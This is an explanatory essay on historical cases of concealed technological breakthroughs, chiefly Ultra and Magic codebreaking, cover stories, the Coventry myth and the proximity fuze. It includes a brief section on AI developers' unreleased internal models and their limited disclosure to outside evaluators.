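# Historical cases of concealed technological breakthroughs and their strategic consequences

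## What it means to hide a technological breakthrough

A concealed breakthrough is a major technical advance whose makers hide its existence, workings or use. The best-known examples come from the Second World War and the Cold War. British and American codebreakers read enemy messages for years without the enemy finding out. Most of the workers who built the American atomic bomb did not know what they were making. A British intelligence agency kept a new form of cryptography secret while academics independently reinvented it, and the Soviet Union ran a vast biological weapons program after signing a treaty that forbade one. Firms do something similar on a smaller scale when they keep an invention as a trade secret instead of patenting it.

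Unlike most secrets, a technical advance rests on facts about nature or mathematics that are open to everybody. A plan of attack, by contrast, exists only in the heads and papers of the people who drew it up, and it loses most of its value once the attack begins. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in machines and living things), wrote in *The Human Use of Human Beings*, a book from the early 1950s, that a law of nature is about the last thing suited to secrecy. A rival who cannot steal the documents or recruit the people who know the secret can still study nature. The holder of a technical secret therefore has to worry about independent discovery as well as theft.

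### Existence, content and use

The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele proposed in 1988 that secrets differ in depth, and Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, applied her distinction to governments. Outsiders know that a shallow secret is being kept but not what it is, whereas they don't know that a deep secret exists at all. Pozen gives the example of an employee whose boss has discussed her performance behind closed doors. If she knows about the meeting, what happened there is a shallow secret and she can decide how hard to try to find out, a decision she can't make if she doesn't know the meeting took place. Pozen treats depth as a matter of degree that depends on how many outsiders know, what sort of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it.

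A technological breakthrough can be concealed at two depths. Secrecy of existence means hiding that a capability exists. Britain's government cryptographers did this for more than twenty years with public-key encryption, which lets strangers exchange coded messages without first sharing a key. Secrecy of content means admitting that a capability exists while hiding how it works or how good it is. In 1980, for example, the Pentagon announced that it could build aircraft that were hard to detect by radar, but kept the method secret.

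Secrecy of use needs its own category. The holder hides that it is using a capability, so that the effects seem to have another cause. Allied commanders did this when they sent a reconnaissance plane to "find" a convoy that codebreakers had already located. The flight provided a cover story, a false but believable explanation for a secret capability's results. This kind of secrecy is hard to place on Pozen's scale, because a government can know all about codebreaking, and employ its own codebreakers, without suspecting that its cipher has been broken.

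The US government has official names for some of these degrees of secrecy. The Federation of American Scientists describes three levels of "special access programs", which are military projects with tighter controls than ordinary classified work. Officials may admit that an acknowledged program exists. The existence of an unacknowledged program is classified, as it once was for Timber Wind, a nuclear rocket project. Waived programs are exempt even from the normal reports to Congress, and only eight senior members of the defense committees may hear of them. So an unacknowledged project can be a deep secret to the public, a shallow secret to most of Congress, and known to a few legislators.

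### The holder's dilemma

Using a secret capability tends to reveal it, but leaving it unused brings no benefit and deters nobody. *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) illustrates this with Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, in which the Soviet Union builds a device that will destroy all life if anyone attacks the country. The device cannot deter an attack because the Soviets have not told anyone about it.

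Most weapons, such as tanks, still work after the enemy learns about them. But a capability that depends on a weakness the other side could fix may stop working once it is revealed. In the 1960s the US Navy could track Soviet ballistic missile submarines, and American leaders kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make their submarines quieter. Then a spy ring told Moscow. The Soviets did make their submarines quieter, and the United States needed years to recover even part of the ability. Announcing such a capability without proof does not help much, because an adversary has good reason to suspect a bluff. A demonstration is more convincing, but it also shows the adversary what to fix.

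Green and Long suggest weighing how rare the capability is against how easily the adversary could counter it. East German intelligence sources described CANOPY WING, an American program of the early 1980s for interfering with Soviet military command systems. If their account is right, the United States had a clear reason to keep the program secret, since the Soviets could have closed the gaps cheaply. The Reagan administration made the opposite choice in 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner. It released intercepted Soviet air defense communications to show that Moscow was lying about the incident. The intercepts were useful, but the method was hardly unique, and the Soviet air defense bureaucracy was likely to resist the expense of changing its procedures. *Conceal or Reveal?*, a later article by Green and Long, states the general pattern: governments are more likely to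 reveal a capability when it could be duplicated and when they doubt the adversary's ability to respond.

A middle course is to reveal what a breakthrough does but hide how it works. A rival who half understands the new system may then spend heavily on defenses against the wrong thing. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* includes this possibility among the reasons for a state to choose carefully what it reveals.

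In wartime, the holder of a secret must decide whether to risk it now or save it for something bigger. *The rational timing of surprise* (Axelrod, 1979) treats cracked codes, spies and new weapons as versions of this problem. In a simplified model, let *v* be the gain from acting on the secret today, *p* the probability that acting exposes it, and *V* the value of still having it tomorrow. Acting yields *v* + (1 − *p*)*V* and waiting yields *V*, so acting is better only when *v* is greater than *pV*.

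Suppose that reading an enemy's cipher will save a hundred ships over the rest of a war, and that acting on one particular message carries a one-in-five chance that the enemy will notice and change the cipher. The expected loss from acting is then twenty ships, so the side reading the cipher should act only to save more than that, and should let a convoy of ten sail into an ambush. If a good cover story cuts the risk of exposure to one in fifty, the expected loss falls to two ships, and that side should warn the convoy. This is why codebreakers put so much work into cover stories.

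Axelrod's own model is richer, but its best policy is also to use the secret only when the stakes pass a threshold. Under such a rule, a holder should use a secret more freely as its remaining value shrinks, for instance when a rival is about to make the same discovery. An outsider who sees no sign of a secret capability in small matters has learned very little, because a careful holder would not use it there. The rule's weak point is that nobody can measure *V*, the value of future occasions for using the secret, and the people who guard the secret have some reason to overestimate it.

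The dilemma between using a breakthrough and hiding it is sharpest when rivals can observe its use or effects. By contrast, a manufacturer that runs a cheaper process inside its own factory can profit from it while competitors see only the price of its goods.

### How secrets end

Concealed breakthroughs come into the open in six main ways, and more than one of them may be at work in the same case.

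- Use in public. Once an army fields a weapon, the enemy can watch it, photograph it and pick through the wreckage.
- Espionage, in which a rival's agents obtain the secret.
- An insider, meaning anyone with authorized knowledge of the program, who tells the press, a legislature or another government. An insider who takes the knowledge to another state is a defector.
- Inference from open traces. Rivals notice odd purchases, a large building with no obvious purpose, or scientists who have stopped publishing.
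- Independent rediscovery, when others make the same advance without knowing of the secret one.
- Deliberate disclosure by the holder.

FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, an online manual on how American officials classify documents, treats secrecy as a way to gain time. A secret lasts until a rival discovers the same thing, someone carelessly discloses it, a spy or leaker deliberately discloses it, or its holder authorizes its release, whichever happens first. Good security can delay careless and deliberate disclosures, but it does not slow a rival's own research.

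The manual also offers a rough model of leakage, in which the chance that a spy passes a secret to an adversary grows in proportion to the number of people who know it. The chance that an outsider overhears the secret seems to grow with the square of that number, because it depends on how many colleagues talk to one another. Doubling the size of a project would then double the danger from spies and quadruple the danger from loose talk. The constants in these formulas are guesses, but the model explains why large projects, which need many people, are often hard to keep secret.

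There is an old disagreement about how long a secret can last. A task force on secrecy convened by the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average, and it warned against counting on more than one year for anything vital. The physicist Frederick Seitz led the group, and its members included Edward Teller, a leading designer of the hydrogen bomb. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, thought this sort of pessimism contradicted the facts. He cited the wartime detection of submarines by sound pulses, which had stayed secret through years of development.

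Neither side had counted cases. Seitz's group offered its figure as a guess, and it was arguing for much less classification, including a cut of as much as 90 percent for scientific and technical information. The historical record would not settle the matter either, because historians can measure how long a secret lasted only after it has come out. Every sample omits the secrets still being kept, which makes secrets look shorter-lived than they are.

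### The feasibility signal

Part of what a rival needs to know is whether a breakthrough is possible. Rivals get this information, the feasibility signal, when they learn that somebody has achieved it, even if they don't yet know how.

Wiener made the classic argument that the one secret of the atomic bomb the United States might have kept was that a bomb was possible, and that the country gave this away to every potential enemy. He compared the scientist to a codebreaker, whose most valuable knowledge is that the message is not gibberish. He reckoned that a scientist who knows a problem has an answer is already about halfway to it. Such a scientist runs no risk of spending a decade on something impossible, can get money and staff more easily, and knows that a failed experiment means the method was wrong, not the whole idea.

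Twenty years later the Defense Science Board's task force came to much the same view. It held that nobody had ever kept the truly important discoveries secret, such as the fact that an atomic bomb can work or that hypersonic flight is possible. It added that Washington and Moscow had tried hard to protect the technique for making hydrogen weapons, yet neither Britain nor China took long to develop them.

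Wiener's "half" is a figure of speech, and the true share varies with the problem. Knowing that a solution exists may be nearly all a rival needs if doubt was the main obstacle, but a rival that lacks uranium, factories and money still has most of the work to do. Wiener expected that scientists anywhere in the world could reproduce the bomb within a few years, but only a handful of countries have built one. To keep rivals from learning that a capability is possible, its holder must hide its existence or disguise its use well enough that nobody suspects it, because admitting to the capability reveals this even if the details stay secret.

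### Five questions for each case

The same five questions can be put to a cipher, a bomb and a bacterial weapon, and they make such different cases comparable.

Cases of concealment differ in what the holder hid and from whom. Governments have kept breakthroughs from allies, legislators and their own troops, as well as from enemies.

The holder of a hidden breakthrough often gains a lead, which is the time by which it is ahead of its nearest rival. Judging what secrecy added requires separating its benefit from that of the invention, which might have been just as useful if it had been public.

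The easiest question to neglect is what harm secrecy did, since much of that harm consists of things that did not happen. Wiener described a type of equation that came up in three unconnected military projects during the war. Secrecy kept the three groups apart, so each had to solve it alone, losing at least six months to a year and a great deal of skilled labor. The Defense Science Board's group credited the American lead in computers and microwave electronics partly to the decision in 1946 to publish wartime research, and suspected that classification sometimes hides more from friends than from enemies. Green and Long add that secrecy hampers planning. Even in classified war games, many players lack clearance for the most secret weapons and have to trust that these exist and will work, which is poor preparation for using them.

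A breakthrough should be counted as secret only until the rival that mattered found out, which may be decades before any official admission.

How the secrecy ended is often disputed, because the party that lost the secret and the party that obtained it may both have reasons to misreport what happened.

### Why the subject has returned

Companies that develop advanced AI now have stronger models than the ones they sell, and they use the stronger models to build the next ones. An internal model is an AI model that its developer uses but has not released. For example, OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before the public did, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025). Some definitions are broader. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also counts models that customers can buy, if the developer relies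 on them for its own research and infrastructure.

The AI research speed-up is the factor by which using AI raises the pace of AI progress. At a factor of two, a developer makes a year's progress in six months. Anthropic, one of the leading developers, uses a doubling as a threshold in its safety policy. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the policy compares the current pace with the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. Outsiders can only partly check this comparison. When the evaluation group METR studied the question inside the company for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

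## Ultra and Magic: acting on broken ciphers without revealing it

The dilemma of using a secret without giving it away came up every day at Bletchley Park, the country estate north-west of London where Britain gathered its codebreakers in 1939. Their main target was Enigma, a cipher machine about the size of a typewriter. When an operator pressed a key, current ran through a plugboard and a set of rotating wheels and lit up a different letter. The wheels moved with every keystroke, so a letter typed twice usually came out differently. Anyone with the same machine and the same settings could turn the message back into German. But the Germans changed the settings daily, and the plugboard alone had more than 140 trillion possible wirings.

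Polish mathematicians worked out the wiring of Enigma's wheels in the 1930s, with help from documents that a German traitor had sold to French intelligence, and they passed their methods to Britain and France shortly before the war. Bletchley built machines called Bombes, which ran through possible settings and rejected those that contradicted a guess at the German text behind part of a message. Good guesses were fairly common because the German services sometimes sent the same text word for word in several ciphers, as the historian Rebecca Ratcliff shows in *Delusions of Intelligence*. Bletchley broke the air force's main key in early 1940 but did not break the navy's until the middle of 1941, after a British boarding party had taken a machine and its instructions from the submarine U-110. The British called the resulting intelligence Ultra. It later included messages in a separate teleprinter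 cipher, which they attacked with an electronic machine called Colossus.

Britain was hiding the fact that it read the traffic month after month, so Ultra is mainly a case of secrecy of use.

### Getting Ultra to commanders

Bletchley read many German messages during the Norwegian campaign of spring 1940, but commanders could make no practical use of them because nobody had worked out how to deliver them safely, according to Harry Hinsley's lecture *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (1992). Hinsley had worked at Bletchley and had since become the official historian of British wartime intelligence.

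Ultra reached field headquarters through Special Liaison Units, small teams of signals and cipher staff organized by Frederick Winterbotham, an air force intelligence officer. Bletchley sent each unit paraphrased intelligence in a cipher of its own. The officer in charge took the message to the commander and the few staff officers on an approved list, waited while they read it, then took it back and destroyed it. Recipients could base orders on the intelligence but could not share it with the people who would carry them out, and they were supposed to avoid places where the enemy might capture them.

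A British-American agreement of June 1943, since released by the US Department of Defense, extended the system of special channels and rules to American field commanders. According to wartime regulations released by the NSA, the American codebreaking agency, the rules were strict because a captured document, a prisoner's remark or "any ill-considered action" based on Ultra might lead the enemy to change his ciphers. The Allies would then lose their view of his operations on every front, so a colonel in Tunisia could not decide for himself to take that risk for one ambush.

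Bletchley's own staff grew from about 120 in 1939 to about 7,000 at the start of 1944. A 2006 Washington Times review of Ratcliff's book puts the number of people who knew the secret at roughly 10,000. Most of them saw only their own part of the work, which reduced the risk of leaks from so large a group. Another review, Times Higher Education's *Misplaced trust in signal security* (2007), cites Ratcliff's point that managers told people plainly how much damage a slip would do.

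### A second source for every attack

Commanders could act on Ultra only if they could plausibly have learned the same thing from another source, such as a prisoner's interrogation or a bearing on a radio transmission. If no such source existed, they had to create one.

The British hid their use of Ultra most systematically in the Mediterranean, where it revealed the sailings of ships supplying the German and Italian armies in North Africa. Before anyone attacked a ship, a British aircraft or submarine had to sight it and radio a report that the enemy would intercept. The crew did not know that headquarters had deliberately sent them to the right place. If seventeen ships were at sea and the British could attack only five that day, planners in Cairo still had to arrange a sighting of each of those five first. Hinsley (1993), in the Cambridge talk *The Influence of ULTRA in the Second World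 War*, said the Axis concluded that Britain had 400 submarines in the area, when it had 25, and a large reconnaissance force on Malta, when it had three aircraft. He gave these figures from memory in answer to a question, so they are better evidence of the kind of mistake the Axis made than of its exact size.

Concealing Ultra was harder in the Atlantic. At first the Allies used it there to steer convoys around groups of German submarines (U-boats), and a staged sighting could not explain why a convoy failed to appear. Even as more U-boats went to sea, they sighted fewer convoys. The British needed a false explanation for the whole pattern, and chose radar. They briefed their airmen, in case of capture, to tell German interrogators that Allied radar could find a submerged U-boat from hundreds of miles away, and they let captured U-boat men write home from prison camp. Allied radar was in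 fact improving fast enough to make the story believable.

The British at first attributed decrypts to "Boniface", an imaginary agent in the German command, when passing them to readers on their own side who were not cleared to know about the codebreaking. Where Bletchley had recovered only part of a message, Boniface would report having seen a badly tattered copy. Security officers also encouraged the German suspicion that Italians were betraying everything, which Ratcliff thinks the Germans were very ready to believe.

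After the German invasion of 1941, Britain sent the Soviet general staff regular summaries of Ultra and said that they came from senior German officers passing news through Switzerland. Churchill wanted to send more, but the officials responsible for Ultra resisted. Enigma messages showed that the Germans were reading Soviet ciphers, so a careless Soviet signal could have revealed the secret to Berlin. Germany never learned it, but the Soviet Union did within about two years, from John Cairncross, a Soviet agent who worked at Bletchley and handed over actual decrypts.

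### Why the German navy kept trusting Enigma

The German navy repeatedly investigated its losses. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, ordered major inquiries in 1941 and 1942. *The German Navy Evaluates Its Cryptographic Security, October 1941* (Mulligan, 1985) examines one of these reviews, which found nothing wrong with the cipher. After the British sank the battleship *Bismarck*, the Germans blamed loose talk and secret agents. They blamed radar and other detection devices when convoys slipped past the U-boats.

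The investigators did take seriously the threat that the Allies might capture a machine together with a list of current settings. They believed this would let the Allies read messages for a few weeks at most. They thought trying every setting on a new day's traffic would take too long to be useful, and they did not imagine machines that could speed up the search enough.

The Germans received their most direct warning in August 1943, when a report reached their military intelligence through Switzerland that the Allies had been reading all orders to U-boats for several months. The report was credited to a Swiss-American in the US Navy Department. In a reply reproduced in Chris Intel Corner's *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States Department of the Navy* (2014), the German navy's cipher security staff ruled out continuous reading but accepted that the Allies might have obtained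 some cipher material from a sunken U-boat. They ordered a precaution with the keyword "Andromeda".

That precaution shows the error in practice. On receiving such a keyword, each operator opened a sealed envelope containing a second word and used its letters to shift the day's wheel order, ring settings and plugboard connections. This helped a little against an enemy who had stolen the list. A British study of the method estimated that a codebreaker with the list would have to try eight wheel orders and 26 sets of plug connections, a few hundred combinations in all. The shift did nothing to stop an enemy who used Bombes to find each day's settings from scratch, because he was looking for unknown settings whether or not they had been shifted.

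The same thing happened in 1944 after the Allies sank two tankers, *Charlotte Schliemann* and *Brake*, that were refuelling U-boats in the Indian Ocean. According to a US Navy history on ibiblio, the Germans re-examined their U-boat meeting points of the previous six months and changed the cipher at once, but again in ways that protected only against captured keys. They came closest to the truth late that year, when one of their analysts, Hans-Joachim Frowein, showed that an enemy could solve the four-wheel naval Enigma from a guess at just 25 letters of text. The navy then began giving U-boats individual keys, a step Dönitz could have taken years earlier, and the Allies could seldom break these keys quickly enough to use them.

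Ratcliff blames the failure more on organization than on the machine. Several German agencies guarded and attacked ciphers separately, cooperated badly, and did not want to admit mistakes or call in outside help. Captured German cryptanalysts sounded complacent, which supports her view. A US Navy report posted on CryptoCellar quotes them calling Enigma unbreakable if operators followed instructions.

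Anyone would have had some of this difficulty, though. The Allies were also slow to realize that German codebreakers were reading the cipher Britain and the United States used for convoys. American analysts suspected it in February 1943, when U-boats changed position suspiciously quickly and then inflicted heavy losses on convoy ON 166, but they could not prove it until May. The Allies replaced the cipher in June. Another US Navy history, ibiblio's *Compromise of Allied Codes and Ciphers by German Naval Communication Intelligence*, explains the delay. An enemy who disguises his source properly always leaves some other explanation open, and a navy is reluctant to replace a major cipher without proof. The analysts got their proof only because three German messages repeated information that the analysts could trace to particular Allied dispatches, a mistake the Allies rarely made.

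### Ten months without the U-boat cipher

On 1 February 1942 the Atlantic U-boats switched to a new key and an Enigma with a fourth wheel, and Bletchley could not read their messages again until December. The Germans made the change as a general security improvement, without having learned of Ultra. But the gap is the nearest thing to an experiment on what Ultra was worth and what the Allies would have lost if it had been exposed.

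*Ultra and the Battle of the Atlantic* (Beesly, Rohwer and Knowles, 1977) comes from a naval symposium where three men who had lived through the battle on different sides compared their accounts. Patrick Beesly had worked in the British Admiralty's submarine tracking room, Kenneth Knowles ran its American counterpart, and Jürgen Rohwer was a German naval veteran and historian. Rohwer calculated what share of North Atlantic convoys the U-boats intercepted.

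| Period | Allied access to U-boat messages | Convoys intercepted |
|---|---|---|
| June to August 1941 | Read without delay | 4% |
| September to December 1941 | Read after short delays | 18% |
| July to December 1942 | None | 34% |
| January 1943 | Often read without delay | 20% |

In the second half of 1942 the Germans had only slightly more U-boats on these routes than a year earlier, so the number of boats alone does not explain the jump. In January 1943 they had far more, about 40 on average, but found a smaller share of the convoys. The comparison is imperfect because German codebreakers were getting better at reading the Allied convoy cipher over the same period. The blackout did little harm in its first months, when most U-boats were hunting off the American coast, where ships were easy to find and the boats had little need for radio.

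The tracking rooms also had some information. Bletchley could still read the cipher used by the escorts that saw U-boats out of port, so Beesly's colleagues knew when a boat had sailed. They guessed at the rest from radio bearings and their sense of how Dönitz thought.

### How far Ultra shortened the war

Hinsley's estimate, the best known, was that Ultra shortened the war in Europe, the Atlantic and the Mediterranean by at least two years and probably by four. He did not think it won the war, since Britain had survived until June 1941 with little help from it, and after that the Soviet Union and the United States made Germany's defeat inevitable.

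He argued that without Ultra, the German commander Erwin Rommel would have broken through to Egypt in the summer of 1942, as the British commander facing him said at the time. He thought the loss of Egypt, and Malta with it, would have delayed Allied victory in North Africa from May 1943 to the summer of 1944 at the earliest, too late for the Normandy landings to take place that year.

The Allies might instead have ignored the Mediterranean and invaded France directly, but then they would have faced the U-boats. Sinkings averaged 282,000 tons a month in the four months to June 1941, then fell to 120,000 a month in the second half of the year. By one calculation, Ultra saved about 350 ships. Hinsley thought that without Ultra the invasion would have been delayed until 1946. He answered the objection that the Allies could have moved ships from the Pacific by arguing that even a delay to spring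 1945 would have been serious, because by then Germany would have finished its coastal defenses, had its V-weapons in full use against Britain, and brought new submarines and jet aircraft into service.

Some historians credit Ultra with a smaller effect on the war. John Ferris of the University of Calgary wrote the authorized history of GCHQ, Bletchley Park's successor, with wide access to its secret files. BBC's *Bletchley Park's contribution to WW2 'over-rated'* reports his view that the public overrates Bletchley and that intelligence never wins a war on its own. MyJoyOnline quotes his estimate that Ultra made victory easier and brought it forward by several months. David Kahn, a well-known historian of codebreaking, went further. He ranked intelligence behind manpower and industry, and thought the Allies would have won with the worst intelligence against the best. Beesly thought the Allies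 would still have won at sea, but later and with much heavier losses.

Hinsley's case is weakest on the atomic bomb. When asked about it, he agreed that the Allies might well have dropped it on Germany, but said that proper counterfactual history could not take it into account. The first bombs were ready in the summer of 1945, so a European war ending in 1947 or 1949 would have had to continue for years after that. This makes the lower end of his range hard to defend, and the upper end seems to require that nobody built the bomb or that nobody would use it on Germany. A shortening of months, or perhaps a year, fits the evidence better.

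### Did Churchill sacrifice Coventry?

On the night of 14 November 1940, German bombers destroyed the center of Coventry and killed more than 500 people. In *The Ultra Secret*, the 1974 book that made the codebreaking famous, Winterbotham wrote that an Ultra message had named the city at about three that afternoon and that he had telephoned the news to Churchill's office. The claim that Churchill let the city burn to protect his source grew from this account. McIver (2002), in *Myth*, traces it to Winterbotham and two other popular writers of the period, Anthony Cave Brown and William Stevenson.

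Winterbotham was an insider, but he wrote from memory. A review published by the CIA called his book a "prolific source of misinformation" and listed basic errors about Japanese ciphers. Historians began to refute the Coventry story almost at once, starting with a 1976 article by N. E. Evans that Strange History (2015) singles out as very important.

The documents contradict the story that Churchill let Coventry be bombed to protect Ultra. On the afternoon of the raid, he was being driven to the country when he opened an intelligence report that predicted an attack on London. According to The Churchill Centre, he turned back to the capital to wait for the bombers. Ultra had revealed that a large raid was coming and had given code names for the targets, but nobody at Bletchley knew that "Korn" meant Coventry. The evidence pointing to the city that afternoon came from a separate source, the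 radio beams that guided the German bombers. Hinsley, who had seen the files, found no substance in claims that Ultra was of use during the Blitz.

The story also ignores that the British could have defended Coventry without exposing Ultra, because the Germans knew Britain could detect the beams, and that would have served as a cover story. Nor did the Royal Air Force act as if it were unaware of the raid. It responded with fighters and a plan to bomb the German airfields, but achieved little because in 1940 it had hardly any means of stopping bombers at night.

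### Magic, Midway and Yamamoto

In 1940 US Army cryptanalysts reconstructed the machine that Japan used for its most secret diplomatic messages, and the Americans called the resulting intelligence Magic. Navy cryptanalysts separately broke part of the Japanese fleet's main code. In May 1942 they learned that the fleet was preparing to attack a place it called "AF". Suspecting that this was Midway, an American island base in the Pacific, they had the garrison send a false, uncoded radio report that its water plant had broken down. A Japanese message soon mentioned that AF was short of water. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the Pacific Fleet, placed his carriers in ambush and sank four Japanese carriers.

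On 7 June, just after the battle, the *Chicago Tribune* reported on its front page that the navy had known the Japanese plan in advance, and listed the enemy's ships by name. The reporter, Stanley Johnston, had seen the details of a secret message from Nimitz while sailing home from the Pacific. The government convened a grand jury, but proving the harm meant explaining the codebreaking to the jurors. The navy refused to do so, and the grand jury declined to indict. The failed prosecution drew more attention to the story, and in August a congressman denouncing the paper in the House said outright that the navy had broken a Japanese code. Japan replaced its main naval codebook that month. Some American officers blamed the *Tribune*, but navies routinely replaced codebooks, and no known Japanese document links the change to the article.

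The Americans knowingly risked revealing their codebreaking when they shot down Admiral Isoroku Yamamoto, the Japanese naval commander. In April 1943 they decrypted a message giving the hour-by-hour itinerary of his visit to bases near Bougainville, in the Solomon Islands. Nimitz asked his intelligence officer whether Japan had anyone as good to replace him, and the officer said it did not. On 18 April sixteen American fighters flew more than 400 miles low over the sea and met Yamamoto's aircraft almost exactly on time.

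The attack was reckless by the standards the British applied to supply ships. No patrol had sighted the admiral's plane beforehand, and a chance meeting so far from base, at that moment, was hard to believe. The Americans spread a story that coastwatchers, Allied observers hidden on the islands, had seen him board, and they said nothing publicly until Tokyo announced his death in May. But by then some of the pilots had discussed the mission with a war correspondent, and only censorship kept his account out of the papers. The Japanese navy investigated and continued to trust its code.

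Nimitz's decision to attack Yamamoto is easier to defend than the way the secret was handled afterward. The Americans would not get a second chance at Yamamoto, and killing him was worth more than sinking another convoy. But the attack risked prompting Japan to switch to a code the Americans could not read, and the decision looks good partly because the gamble succeeded.

### Marshall's letters to Dewey

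In September 1944, the US presidential election threatened to expose Magic. Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate, had learned that the United States had been reading Japanese diplomatic messages before the attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941, and he could have accused President Roosevelt of ignoring the warning. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, feared that this accusation would reveal the source. He sent an officer in civilian clothes to Dewey with a sealed letter. It began by asking Dewey to stop reading unless he agreed to keep its contents secret. Dewey thought he already knew some of it and did not want to bind himself, so he handed it back.

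Two days later Marshall sent a second letter on easier terms, allowing Dewey to keep it and show it to one adviser. Marshall explained that Japan still used some of the same ciphers, and that the best source on Hitler's intentions was the Japanese ambassador in Berlin, who reported his conversations to Tokyo. As an example of the harm an accident could do, he wrote that American agents in Lisbon had secretly searched the Japanese embassy's offices without telling the codebreakers. Japan had then changed the code its military attachés used all over the world, and more than a year later the Americans had not broken the new one. Marshall added that the president did not know he was writing. Dewey kept the secret throughout the campaign, which he lost.

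Marshall had protected the secret by sharing it with Dewey, an opponent with a strong motive to use it. The approach depended on Dewey's character, and it worked because Marshall could show him that lives would be lost if the secret came out. Marshall's letters to Dewey became public in December 1945, during the congressional inquiry into Pearl Harbor.

### What a government loses by quoting its decrypts

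Britain had learned in 1927 how damaging it could be to reveal that it was reading another country's ciphers. That May the police raided the London offices of Arcos, a Soviet trading company, looking for a missing military document. They didn't find it, and the government, which wanted to break off relations with Moscow, needed better evidence of Soviet subversion. Prime Minister Stanley Baldwin read decrypted Soviet telegrams aloud in the House of Commons, and the government published a selection.

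Ministers had used Soviet decrypts in public before, in 1920 and 1923, and the codebreakers had recovered each time. After Arcos the Soviet government moved its diplomatic messages to one-time pads, which use each key for a single message and cannot be broken if the users follow the rules. The decrypts had strengthened a speech, but Britain lost its best source of information on Soviet diplomacy. Alastair Denniston, who ran the codebreaking agency at the time, still headed it when it moved to Bletchley Park and remained bitter about what the politicians had done.

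### Silence until 1974

Britain kept Ultra secret after the war partly because several governments went on using Enigma and similar machines, and the British did not want to warn them. Officials in 1945 also worried that Germans would use Ultra to claim, as many had after 1918, that their army had not been fairly defeated. So the official histories and Churchill's memoirs described decisions without mentioning the intelligence behind them. Hinsley points out that these books already included the effects of Ultra, but their writers either did not know of it or were not allowed to mention it. For thirty years, historians' accounts of Rommel's supply problems and Dönitz's failure to find convoys left out a main cause.

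The secret had begun to come out before Winterbotham's book. A Polish account of 1967 claimed that Poles had solved Enigma, and in 1973 the French intelligence officer Gustave Bertrand published his own detailed version. Deutsch, in *The Historical Impact of Revealing the Ultra Secret*, is surprised that English-speaking historians took so little notice, and blames their indifference to books in other languages. The British government let Winterbotham publish in 1974 and then released the decrypts themselves. Hinsley's official history began to appear at the end of the decade.

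Heinz Bonatz, a former head of the German navy's codebreaking service, insisted in a history he wrote in 1970 that naval Enigma had been secure. He knew of the Polish claim to have broken Enigma, and the Americans had admitted decades earlier to breaking Japanese machine ciphers. But he had talked to many of his former opponents since the war, and he argued that the Allies would never have kept quiet about such a triumph.

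## The proximity fuze and Window: weapons held back so they would not be copied

Staged reconnaissance flights could hide Ultra because codebreaking leaves no physical evidence at the scene of an attack, but a new weapon usually does. In the Second World War the Allies had two devices that an enemy could copy from what fell to the ground: the proximity fuze, which made a shell explode when it came near its target, and Window, strips of foil that confused radar. Commanders worried more that the enemy would use these devices than that he would find a defense against them.

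### A radio set in a shell

An anti-aircraft gunner in 1940 had to estimate how long a shell would take to reach a moving plane and set a clockwork fuze to burst at that moment. The estimate was usually wrong, and Invention & Technology's *Deadly Accuracy* gives a figure of about 2,400 shells for each aircraft shot down.

The proximity fuze made the estimate unnecessary. It was a small radio transmitter and receiver in the nose of the shell. The transmitter sent out a continuous wave, and a nearby aircraft reflected some of it. Because the shell and the aircraft were moving relative to each other, the reflected wave had a slightly different frequency, and the two waves combined to make a beat, like the throbbing of two notes slightly out of tune. The beat grew stronger as the shell approached. At a set strength it tripped an electronic switch, which sent a stored charge through a tiny wire,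 whose heat set off the explosive.

A British scientist, W. A. S. Butement, had already devised the basic circuit. The hard part was making it survive being fired from a gun. The parts had to withstand a jolt 20,000 times the force of gravity and a spin of about 500 turns a second, and fit into the space of a pint milk bottle. In August 1940 the American government gave the problem to a group under Merle Tuve, a physicist at the Carnegie Institution in Washington. Tuve's group shot vacuum tubes out of guns, dropped them from heights and spun them until they had some that did not break. For power they used a battery with its acid sealed in a glass capsule. Firing the shell broke the glass, and the shell's spin spread the acid over the plates.

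In a test in January 1942, 52 percent of the fuzes worked. That August the cruiser *Cleveland* fired them at three radio-controlled target planes and destroyed them all with four bursts on the first morning of a planned two-day trial. Howeth, who served on the ship, gives an eyewitness account of the firing in *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (1963). On 5 January 1943, off Guadalcanal, the cruiser *Helena* shot down a Japanese dive bomber with its second salvo of shells carrying the fuze.

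During 1943 the navy's five-inch guns fired about 9,100 proximity-fuzed shells and 27,200 time-fuzed shells at aircraft. The proximity shells were a quarter of the total but scored 51 percent of the hits, so each was about three times as effective as a time-fuzed shell. Their bursts looked much like those of other shells, so a Japanese pilot who survived had little reason to suspect anything but better gunnery.

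### Why the fuze stayed at sea

The Combined Chiefs of Staff, who directed the British and American war effort, banned the fuze wherever the enemy might recover a shell that had failed to explode. Duds fired over the ocean sank, so the ban barely affected the navy's defense of its ships, but it did stop warships from using the fuze when they bombarded enemy-held coasts.

Henry Arnold, who commanded the US Army Air Forces, had advised against developing the fuze, fearing that the enemy would copy it or learn to jam it. His fear was reasonable, because by 1943 the Allies were sending hundreds of bombers at a time over German anti-aircraft guns, while German bombers seldom flew over Allied guns. If both sides had the fuze, German gunners would have many more targets than Allied gunners.

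The ban hurt American artillery, which fought through Italy and Normandy without the fuze, but nobody has a good measure of how much. Part of the delay had other causes. A howitzer needed a smaller fuze than a naval gun, and the army had to find out how high above the ground a shell should burst. In its tests, the best height ranged from 30 feet for the smallest gun to 72 feet for one of the largest.

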